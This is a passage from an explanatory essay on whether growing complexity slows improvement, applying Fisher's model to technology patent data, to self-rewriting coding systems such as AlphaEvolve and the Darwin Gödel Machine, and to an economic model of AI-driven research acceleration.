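The result supports the model's general prediction, but the measure is crude. Basnet and Magee's *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions* (2016), an earlier version of the study, reports the highest counts for aircraft and electric power transmission and some of the lowest for CT and MRI scanners, even though scanners are complex machines. Either the parts of scanners interfere with each other less than those of aircraft, or scanner patents describe problems differently. Technologies that process information may also improve quickly for other reasons, such as the benefits of making components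 smaller. Basnet and Magee repeated the calculation for 20 random groups of 14 technologies and always found a positive correlation, but they drew all the groups from the same 27 technologies.

### Language models that rewrite programs

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, an early design for a self-improving program, can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the change is beneficial (*Self-Reference in Large Language Models*, 2026). It therefore makes no harmful changes, and complexity would slow it mainly by making proofs harder to find.

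Two systems from 2025 judge changes by tests instead of proofs. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the better programs serve as examples for later proposals. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that applies a similar method to its own code. It edits the code, tests the new version on programming tasks and keeps an archive of versions as starting points for further changes. The agent improves only the code around its language model and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

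These systems meet few of the conditions behind Orr's result. A language model can read a program before changing it, so its proposals are not random in Fisher's sense. It can confine a change to one function or rewrite several together, and the system can return to an earlier version. The systems still depend on good tests, and a test can miss damage to abilities it does not measure.

A record of a self-improving system's progress would not be enough to tell whether complexity slows it. Suppose the share of changes that help falls from 30% to 10% during a search. In Fisher's model, this means that the scaled mutation size x has risen 2.4-fold. If only one factor changed, the number of traits could have increased sixfold, the distance to the optimum could have fallen to 41% of its earlier value, or the changes to the code could have become 2.4 times as large. To separate these explanations,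 researchers would have to measure how many parts each change affects and how much room for improvement remains.

### Measurements of AI-led research

AI systems also contribute to research on their successors more broadly. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model this as a loop. Better AI systems make researchers more productive, research makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms make the next AI systems better. Progress can accelerate without more staff or computing power if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

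(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability).

Each quantity is the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency both seem to have roughly tripled each year. They set the third quantity at 6.5, using an index that combines results from many capability tests. The product therefore exceeds 1 if one more point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate the actual increase at 9%, which gives a product of about 0.6.

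On these figures, AI research cannot yet sustain its own acceleration, although Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is getting stronger. But they also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold each year. With that figure, if research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the estimated 9% would be enough to sustain acceleration. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again. OpenAI, for instance, reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

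The productivity estimate is uncertain because it relies on engineers' reports about their own work. In surveys, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic reported about 4 times for one of its models. Anthropic's engineers also merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but their progress may not have increased by as much.

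Bottlenecks could stop an acceleration even if the product exceeds 1 for a time. If two necessary processes each use half of the computing power, and AI makes one of them a hundred times more efficient, the whole becomes only about twice as efficient because the other process has not changed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where researchers can check results easily, for instance in making a finished model run faster, and less in designing new kinds of network.

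None of these figures measures n, so they neither confirm nor refute a cost of complexity. The return to research falls when improvements become harder to find, but that could happen because the number of connections is growing or because researchers have already made the easy improvements. A direct test would have AI agents make the same kinds of improvement to programs that perform equally well but differ in how many parts depend on one another. If the agents needed more attempts in the more connected programs, and the gap widened as connections were added, complexity would be slowing them.
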